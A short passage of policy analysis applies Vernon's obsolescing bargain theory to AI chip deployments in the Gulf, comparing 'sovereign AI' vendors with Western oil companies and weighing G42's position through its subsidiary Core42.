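None of these analysts seems to mention the obsolescing bargain, and no published work appears to apply it to AI chips in the Gulf. Applying it there is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, one on foreign investment and one on AI and export controls.

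*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest historical comparison, between companies that sell "sovereign AI" and the Western oil companies that operated in the Middle East. The paper acknowledges an important difference: oil companies came to extract something the host already had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing something new.

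The history of oil contracts is less encouraging for host countries than Vernon's theory. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership and control, but governments that could not scrutinise the companies' operations still had little real authority. G42 may be better placed than those governments because its subsidiary Core42 already runs AI chips.
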